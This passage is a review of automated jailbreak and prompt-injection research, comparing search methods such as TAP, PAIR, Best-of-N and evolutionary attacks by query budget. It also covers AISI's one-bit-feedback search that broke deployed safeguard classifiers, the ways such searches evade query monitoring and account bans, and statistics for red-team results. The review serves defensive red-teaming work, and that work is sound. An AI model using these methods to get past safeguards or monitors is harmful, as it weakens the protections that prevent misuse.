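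The targets were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two small open-weight models rather than commercial systems. Lapid and colleagues report that the models answered requests they had refused without the suffix, and that suffixes evolved on one model could work on another. So the attack can succeed with text output alone, but measuring how much selection contributed would require a comparison with 1,000 random suffixes. The best suffixes were meaningless strings, which a second model could probably detect.

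### Attacks compared at equal cost

Success rates from separate papers can't show whether such a search beats independent attempts, because the papers use different budgets, requests and judges. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger have this problem.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the amount of computation they used, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The four were gradient-based optimisation, self-refinement (in which a language model revises its own prompt), sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic search. They fitted each attack's results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form this is

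S(C) = S_max·(1 − e^(−C/c)),

where C is the computation used, S_max is the ceiling, and c sets how quickly the attack approaches it. The score reaches 63% of the ceiling at C = c and 95% at C = 3c. One attack can therefore have a higher ceiling while another is faster.

A fitted ceiling isn't necessarily a real limit, because slow growth caused by differences in request difficulty can look like a ceiling in a short run.

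Prompting-based attacks tended to use computation most efficiently, ahead of optimisation-based ones. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of update from the same starting state, and the prompt-based updates made more progress. Prompting-based attacks also combined high success with high stealth, and misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. These results are evidence for prompt-based updates over numerical optimisation, but they don't establish where genetic search ranks or whether it beats independent attempts.

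Computation is also an awkward measure for attacks that only have API access. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, point out that nobody outside the company can calculate it exactly for a commercial model, and that two attacks using equal computation may send very different numbers of queries to the target. They counted queries instead, and gave 11 attacks up to 100 queries for each of 200 HarmBench requests. When an attack needed a model to write its prompts, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and calls to it didn't count towards the limit. The table shows seven of the attacks. The last column averages over two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o, and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

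| Attack | Use of earlier results | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | All five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | None | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates prompts from a pool | 78.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| PAIR | Revises after each answer | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Keeps an archive of varied prompts | 96.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
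| TAP | Grows and prunes a tree of prompts | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| ReNeLLM | Mostly rewrites and disguises the request | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, did much worse than Best-of-N on every target. Its settings (eight rounds with a population of ten) may have stopped it before it used all 100 queries, but that can't explain much of the gap, because Best-of-N needed only 42.5 queries on average, even counting each failure as 100.

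Other searches did better, but unevenly. TAP and PAIR comfortably beat Best-of-N on GPT-4o, but on one of the gpt-oss models TAP succeeded on 22.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 71.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals may have hindered AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its strategy from the target's answers. The same may be true of TAP. If all refusals look alike, the search can't tell which prompts are closer to succeeding. This doesn't affect Best-of-N, because it doesn't use the answers to choose its next prompt.

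The ranking also depends on the number of queries allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries but trailed it 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. A red team that can make only a few queries per request might therefore reasonably choose TAP.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues allowed only 20 queries per request and included three commercial models, all since superseded. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also added their own attack, ReCode, which combines a single rewrite by the attacker model with random alterations and a fixed disguise. ReCode doesn't refine its prompts in response to the target's answers.

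| Target | Best-of-N | TAP | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 60% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36% | 31% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 50% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 12% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 43% | 46% |

On all three commercial models, TAP found more jailbreaks than Best-of-N with the same number of queries to the target. But it also made 45 to 49 calls to the attacker model per request, so it didn't use less compute overall. The comparison favours TAP for a red team limited mainly by access to the target. It doesn't show how much selection helped, because TAP also used a language model to write its prompts, while Best-of-N altered text at random.

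### Mutations written by a language model

An experiment outside jailbreaking suggests that evolutionary search can work much better when a language model writes the mutations. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for formulas that fit data, in which a language model proposes the mutations. Replacing these with random mutations, while keeping the rest of the search the same, lowered average accuracy over five runs on two datasets.

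The need is greater when an attack extends over several messages. *EvoFlint* (2026), an evolutionary search for such attacks, found that random edits could not keep a conversation coherent. It gives the mutating model the transcript of the failed conversation so that the model can work out where the attempt went wrong. Summaries worked less well because they left out wording the model needed to do this. The exact mix of mutation types made little difference.

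A model that reads the transcript can also get more information from each query. Comparing a child with its parent gives a (1+1) strategy at most one bit, while the target's answer may show that it misinterpreted the request or refused because of a particular phrase. Two candidates with the same score can therefore lead to different next steps. This advantage shrinks when the target always refuses in the same words, and disappears if the only feedback is whether the system blocked the input.

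### Searches against published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known demonstration of this kind of search, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Attack success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. The search kept a database of promising candidates and gave some of them to a language model, along with written feedback and a numerical score from a second model, so that the first model could write a new candidate.

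They used this search only against prompt injection defences. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The test environment can check whether the agent carried out the action, which is easier than judging whether text is harmful.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|
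| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Separate the user's instructions from untrusted text | Over 95% for each |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

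Nasr and colleagues instead trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning to test the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. These results are strong evidence that the defences were weak, but only indirect evidence about evolutionary search for jailbreaks.

These results also provide little evidence about small budgets. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Against the detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An attacker with API-only access would usually lack that score.

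Human contestants did better still on a selected set of scenarios, collectively succeeding every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so their combined result doesn't show how well a typical red-teamer would do, but it does show that the search missed attacks that people could find.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller search, also for prompt injections. The search starts from existing attacks and keeps a ranked list of candidates. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the top five, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes one new candidate. The search runs for only six steps for each combination of a hidden instruction and a place to hide it.

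Six steps take more than six queries because the search tries each candidate on several user tasks and counts the successes. Each trial returns only success or failure, but the count gives a graded score, so a candidate that succeeds on three tasks out of ten ranks above one that succeeds on a single task. The count can't rank the candidates if they all fail on every task.

Ma and colleagues argue that six steps are enough because the model reasons about each change instead of guessing, and must switch strategies when progress stops. They tested AutoDojo and four earlier attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, giving each attack the same number of trials on the target.

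| Defence | AutoDojo | Best of the four earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% |

One earlier attack beat AutoDojo against DRIFT, another defence, and one tied with it against ROPE. AutoDojo also starts with injections produced by two of the four earlier attacks, which may explain part of its lead. Two of the attacks it was compared with train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which generally takes many trials, so giving every attack the same small budget may put these two at a disadvantage.

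### The capability gap

If the model that writes the prompts is so important, a more capable one should find more jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports a test of this on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitated human red-teamers.

Success depended on the gap in capability between the two models, along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. For a given target, such a curve has the form

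ASR = 1/(1 + e^(−(kδ + b))),

where δ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and k and b are fitted constants. With hypothetical values of k = 2 and b = 1, an attacker equal to its target succeeds 73% of the time. At δ = −1 it succeeds 27% of the time, and at δ = −2 only 5%. An attacker that was adequate against one generation of models can therefore become nearly useless against the next.

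The researchers forecast from this curve that human red-teamers will succeed less and less often, because models improve while human abilities stay roughly the same. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed no sign of this in 2025, when people still outperformed the automated search. People's ability to attack also isn't fixed if they use AI models as assistants.

The forecast also calls for caution because more capable targets are often newer, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to refuse. Some of the apparent effect of capability could then be due to better safety training. The law also describes one kind of attack, and a different way of constructing prompts could shift the whole curve.

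He and colleagues' attacker model had only 7 billion parameters and was much weaker than GPT-5, so a stronger one might also have improved the performance of AutoDAN, TAP and PAIR in their experiments. They repeated the experiments with a second attacker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it was about the same size.

### Better proposals or better selection?

These results suggest that, with few queries, the quality of the proposed prompts matters more than the rule for selecting among them. A simple calculation also supports this. Suppose a search has 20 queries and starts with prompts that work 2% of the time. If selection doubles that rate after ten queries, the search succeeds 46% of the time, compared with 33% if the rate never improves. If the search instead tries 20 independent prompts that each have a 10% chance of working, at least one works 88% of the time, because the higher rate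 applies to every query.

ReCode is the clearest example. It used the same 7-billion-parameter attacker model as TAP and did not refine its prompts, yet it did much better than TAP on four of the five targets and about equally well on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the rewriting step, its average success rate fell from 81% to 27%, but that version made only five attempts per request instead of up to 20, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of rewriting. ReNeLLM's results in the larger experiment are similar evidence, because it needed only 3.9 queries on average, which left few chances to select among the target's answers.

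In the study of capability gaps, changing the model that judged the attempts hardly affected ASR@25, while changing the attacker had a large effect. If selection accounted for most of the success, a better judge should have helped more. But the judges may all have been good enough for the task, and the test did not include runs without selection.

Two other findings seem relevant but are hard to interpret. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. Independent attempts would also succeed early on the easiest requests, so this doesn't show that later refinement was useless. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that an evolutionary attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded 88% of the time when its mutation rate varied at random, though a rate that adapted to the search's progress worked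 better and faster. This experiment tested how much to change at each step and didn't test whether to keep the better candidate.

The best evidence that selection can matter comes from a different problem. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), language models rewrite computer programs, including one that packs circles into a square. Choosing parents at random gave the slowest progress. Always building on the best program so far, the closest equivalent of a (1+1) strategy, did better, but not as well as choosing at random with a preference for high scorers. So selection can help even when a language model writes the mutations, and a (1+1) rule may be too greedy. But refused prompts usually don't have a precise score that can improve in small steps, as circle packings do.

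The missing experiment for jailbreaks would keep the attacker model, the starting prompts, the judge and the number of queries fixed, and change only how the search uses its results. One version would write every prompt afresh, without seeing earlier attempts. A second would revise earlier prompts chosen at random, a third would revise only the highest-scoring ones, and a fourth would follow the (1+1) rule, which always revises the single best prompt. If revising the highest-scoring prompts did no better than revising random ones, selection would be adding nothing.

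A further comparison could show the attacker model either the scores of its earlier prompts or the target's answers, but not both, to separate their effects. Running the same tests with random mutations would show whether good proposals make selection unnecessary or more useful. They plausibly make it more useful, since selection can help only when some proposals come closer to a jailbreak than others.

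These experiments would need more requests than most benchmarks use. With 100 requests per method and success rates near 50%, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference equally reliably takes nearly 400 requests per method, or fewer if every method attacks the same requests and the analysis compares them request by request.

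## Deployed systems that answer with a refusal or a block

An attacker running a search against a commercial service also has to get past safeguard classifiers, which may return only one bit of feedback (blocked or not), and avoid having their account closed.

### The human baseline

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples that Claude generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all eight.

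The contest drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, or roughly 11 hours and 900 chats each. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was nearly universal, but it needed parts of the answer fed in for the last question.

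Anthropic gives two reasons why the contest was easier than real misuse. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers in response.

Anthropic has since replaced this system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the new system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The new system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic, so it did not achieve this by blocking large numbers of ordinary users.

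### An automated search with one-bit feedback

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated evolutionary search had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed safeguard classifiers. The search's only feedback was whether the classifier blocked each input. It used about 660,000 queries ($330) against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 queries ($210) against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

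One-bit feedback therefore doesn't rule out a successful search. In AISI's tests, random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, so how the search used its feedback mattered. But the query budgets were large. The search against Anthropic's classifiers used about twice as many queries as the total number of chats by all 339 contestants, and 66 times the 10,000-query limit common in the image experiments. Queries cost 50 cents or less per 1,000, so money limited the search much less than the number of queries did.

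An ordinary customer could not simply have repeated this search, because the accounts used against OpenAI were exempt from bans, and AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. The search attacked only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers added a basic jailbreak that people had found, which AISI considers much easier to develop than an attack on the classifiers.

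The $330 and $210 exclude the cost of inventing the method, which took months. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. But this work only has to be done once, and anyone who obtained working code would pay for little more than the queries. AISI withheld the code, the successful inputs and some details of the algorithm.

AISI advises providers to look at many queries together rather than judge each one alone. A search like this sets off the classifier repeatedly before it succeeds, so providers are much more likely to notice it that way. AISI doubts that better classifiers would be enough by themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against this particular attack.

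### The trail of near-identical queries

A (1+1) search with sparse mutations is easy to notice because each child is almost a copy of its parent. Suppose the candidate has 500 tokens, and the provider stores a short code, called a hash, for each of its 491 runs of ten consecutive tokens. Replacing one token changes at most ten runs, so parent and child share at least 481, or 98%. After 20 accepted replacements, the candidate still shares at least 291 runs, or 59%, with the original. A searcher who resends inputs to compare candidates with noisy scores also sends exact duplicates.

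Larger changes would leave a fainter trail, but they would also make the parent's score a poorer guide to the child's.

Researchers first built detectors for such trails to protect image classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes three of them. One converts each account's queries into compact codes and looks for codes that are too similar. Blacklight hashes overlapping windows of each query, much as in the example above. Boundary Detection flags accounts that send many images near the boundary between two labels.

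All three have weaknesses. At least one attack gets past Blacklight, and both similarity checks can flag harmless series of images, such as stills from a security camera. An attacker with several accounts can get around per-account limits. Boundary Detection may also detect an attack too late, since an attacker whose images have reached the boundary is probably close to success. A paper cited in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) concludes in its title that defences that keep a record of earlier queries are "not yet secure against black-box attacks".

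For text, Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the related problem of detecting companies that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers through many accounts and training another model on them. Khilar placed 50 simulated accounts of this kind among real chatbot users and tested whether a provider could spot them from a week of queries, without payment or network data.

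When the 50 accounts sent questions from a ready-made dataset, the detectors caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. When the accounts mixed in ordinary questions, the best detector still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, while two others caught none.

The failures matter at least as much for a real provider. No detector was both sensitive and well calibrated when attackers made up 2.5% or less of all accounts, and 50 attacking accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. A campaign that grew slowly could also distort the detectors' baseline for normal traffic. When harmless groups ran a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts, they set off Khilar's main detector in about 80% of weeks. Because ordinary users also coordinate, a campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the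 most distinctive harmless group that week.

Jailbreak searches are hard to catch by similarity alone, because companies also send large numbers of near-identical prompts for ordinary reasons, such as filling in a template. Khilar's main detector treats tight clusters of near-duplicates as typical of harmless groups, so it might overlook a sparse-mutation search.

However, the classifier also blocks many of a jailbreak search's queries, which is a second sign of the search that Khilar's detectors did not use. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, 1,000 ordinary queries would produce 0.5 refusals on average, while a search of the same size with half its queries blocked would produce 500. Some legitimate users, such as biologists, will have far more refusals than average, but few are likely to have both hundreds of refusals and hundreds of near-copies.

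Blocks could also help a provider find linked accounts. When Khilar's detector was given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, although this test assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size.

### What account enforcement does to a search

Providers can respond to a suspicious account without closing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access, or suspend or ban it.

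Bans increase the number of accounts a search needs. If half of 660,000 queries triggered a flag, and the provider closed each account after 200 flags, the search would use up 1,650 accounts. That would stop most individuals, but perhaps not a well-funded organisation. Khilar cites a 2026 Anthropic report of model copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Blocking that becomes stricter during a search can also make its scores incomparable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If this change comes halfway through a (1+1) search, the parent was scored under the lenient setting but every later child is scored under the strict one, so the search will reject children that are better than their parent. Scoring the parent again would fix this but would probably raise more flags.

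### Automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The largest published test on recent Claude models used far fewer queries per request than AISI's search. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests. This red-team study also recorded how early TAP's successes came. Its current version adds a newer model, Fable 5.1, and replaces the original three judges with five from different companies. An answer counts as a jailbreak only if four of the five judges call it harmful.

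| Attack family | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Grows and prunes a tree of prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | Revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| PAP | Rewrites the request once, persuasively | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | Applies fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The PAIR figures come from incomplete runs, which covered 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. The other runs were complete.

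With Franco's settings, a standard TAP search sends at most 36 prompts per request. So a search with few prompts can still get single harmful answers from well-defended models, for at least some requests. The study does not measure whether the successful prompts would work again. A language model writes TAP's prompts, so the results can't be attributed to sparse mutation.

These results also don't show how much selection helped. On Fable 5, TAP succeeded 12 times as often as PAP, but it also had many more attempts. On Fable 5.1, TAP's extra attempts and the feedback from them raised the success rate by only about one percentage point over PAP's single persuasive rewrite.

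Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against TAP came largely from declining to reply. Across the TAP and PAP tests, Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that did get a reply, TAP's success rates were much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

For someone attacking a deployed service, though, an empty reply is still a failure. Some of the empty replies may have been blocks by a safeguard classifier, and leaving those out ignores a defence that worked. The overall success rate is the better guide to whether an attack gets through, while the rate among non-empty replies is more useful for comparing the models behind the safeguards.

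The percentages also depend heavily on the judges. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the answers that reached the panel, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. Requiring all five judges to agree lowers the combined TAP and PAP rate from 5.76% to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, from 2.72% to 0.82% for Fable 5, and from 8.19% to 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 remains the most robust under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looks less robust than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough.

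Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, so part of the higher success rate against Fable 5.1 may reflect a stronger attacker. The panel saw only answers that a first scorer had flagged, so it could not recover jailbreaks that the scorer missed. Nobody has audited the results by hand at scale. The requests also range from malware and child exploitation to copyright infringement and financial advice. On the cybersecurity requests, TAP succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 11.4% against Opus 4.8.

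### FAR.AI's fixed attacks

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous areas. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built 1,500 attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

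Each attack was first tested on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, it was tested on 24, and then on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
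|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound on the cost if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

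On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal attacks, compared with 77% of the expert-chosen ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Neither set of attacks adapted to the target's answers, so the difference is due to better proposals rather than selection. An evolutionary search that starts with random combinations would have to improve them a great deal to match an expert's first attempts.

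The two zeros are less conclusive than they look, partly because the automated judges were strict. In a hand-labelled sample, they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. An attack that worked on 80% of requests could therefore score below the 75% threshold.

Timm and colleagues left out every attack that searches iteratively against the target, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether an evolution strategy could break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

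### The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks

That same month, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on cyber tasks, including long ones in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

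This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the attackers had very different information. FAR.AI sent attacks it had written in advance. OpenAI showed AISI's experts its safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' decisions in real time. An expert who can read why the monitor flagged an attempt knows what to change next, whereas someone searching from an ordinary account may learn only that the attempt was flagged.

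AISI also tested GPT-5.6 earlier, before OpenAI published the system card on July 9. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported. Neither test shows how long an outside expert would need without the extra information.

Results for other models suggest that adaptive experts can succeed where FAR.AI's attacks fail. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic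 disabled the model for all users. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about a month later.

Automated search did less well in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks with several methods, including optimisation-based search and reinforcement learning. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. The jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards active, and none after further fixes. It completed 83.0% with blocking switched off, so the jailbreak had barely reduced the model's ability.

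A jailbreak is much less likely to work throughout a long task than on a single question. If an attack has an independent 99% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps. A search that scores candidates on one answer could therefore find inputs that almost always succeed on a single answer but usually fail on a task that long.

### Newer models

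OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how quickly success would grow if an attacker kept trying or adapted to the refusals.

More recent evidence on OpenAI's models is mostly about what they can do, not how well they resist attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) ran both models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

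Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a newer model is not always harder to jailbreak. But the best safeguards have improved considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

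## What the results mean for red-teaming budgets

A red team that finds no jailbreaks still has to ask how much its clean result rules out.

### What a clean result proves

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

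because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 clean attempts the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes three million clean attempts.

This is a weak guarantee. If the true rate is at the limit, repeating the same test would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should expect a repeat to produce at least one success about half the time.

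If n attempts produce no detected jailbreaks, a judge that misses 23.6% of real ones, as FAR.AI's did, raises the upper limit on the success rate from 3/n to about 3.9/n. That limit applies to the average rate across requests. Ten attempts at each of 100 requests add up to 1,000, but each request has had only ten, so its own rate could be as high as 26%.

The bound covers only the attack that the team sampled. A long run of random search with no successes, like AISI's, would correctly show that random attempts rarely work, but it would be badly misleading if a search using feedback could break the system.

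An adaptive search has no fixed p for the formula to bound. Suppose a search must make five successive improvements before it gets a harmful answer, and each takes 400 queries on average. There is an 89% chance that it gets no harmful answer in the first 1,000 queries, in which case the formula would put the rate below 0.3%. Yet the chance that it succeeds within 5,000 queries is more than 99%. If the prompt it finds works half the time, a million further queries with that prompt would produce about 500,000 harmful answers, while the formula would have predicted fewer than 3,000.

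The formula does work for such a search if each whole run counts as one trial. If twenty runs from independent starting points all fail to find a jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that the chance of another run succeeding is below about 14%. At 1,000 queries per run, even that modest conclusion takes 20,000 queries, and it doesn't apply to longer runs or a different searcher.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

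Since no test can match the traffic of a large service, a developer has to extrapolate. SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker makes more attempts at the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

The method starts by estimating, for each prompt in a small test set, the probability p that the model gives the harmful output. Even a tiny p is useful. Each p is converted to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and a straight line is fitted between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst prompt in a larger set. Along this line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

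For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. If p is the success rate, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will succeed 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 will succeed 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no jailbreaks.

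Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on prompts asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

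A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate within it is much more informative than a count of zero. The main limitation is that most of the experiments used token probabilities, which a developer has and an outside red team mostly doesn't. The method also assumes that the larger set of prompts comes from the same source as the test set, so it covers only an attacker who keeps sending more of the same kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

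### A query count needs a searcher

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On October 19, it announced that it had succeeded. On eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of classifiers, its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

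Anthropic named the system Anvil when it published the details in November. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported them in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many separate copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy attacks the target over several messages and adjusts its approach based on the replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
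|---|---|---|
| Requests before the first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning | about 102,200 | 435 |
| Cyber tasks completed, by Anthropic's strict rule | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| Requests sent in the whole leak test | about 2.04 million | about 132,000 |

The cyber row counts combinations of a task and a model. The experts reported 11 successes, but 9 of them did not meet Anthropic's requirement that the protected model do all the work, because a less protected model had helped write or run the attack.

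The first row's ratio of 235 compares one first success with another, and first successes depend heavily on luck. If each searcher had a constant chance of success per request, these two numbers would be compatible with any true ratio from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was very probably faster, but the ratio is too uncertain to base a budget on. Its success count after a fixed number of requests is more reliable. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks were about equally severe on both sides.

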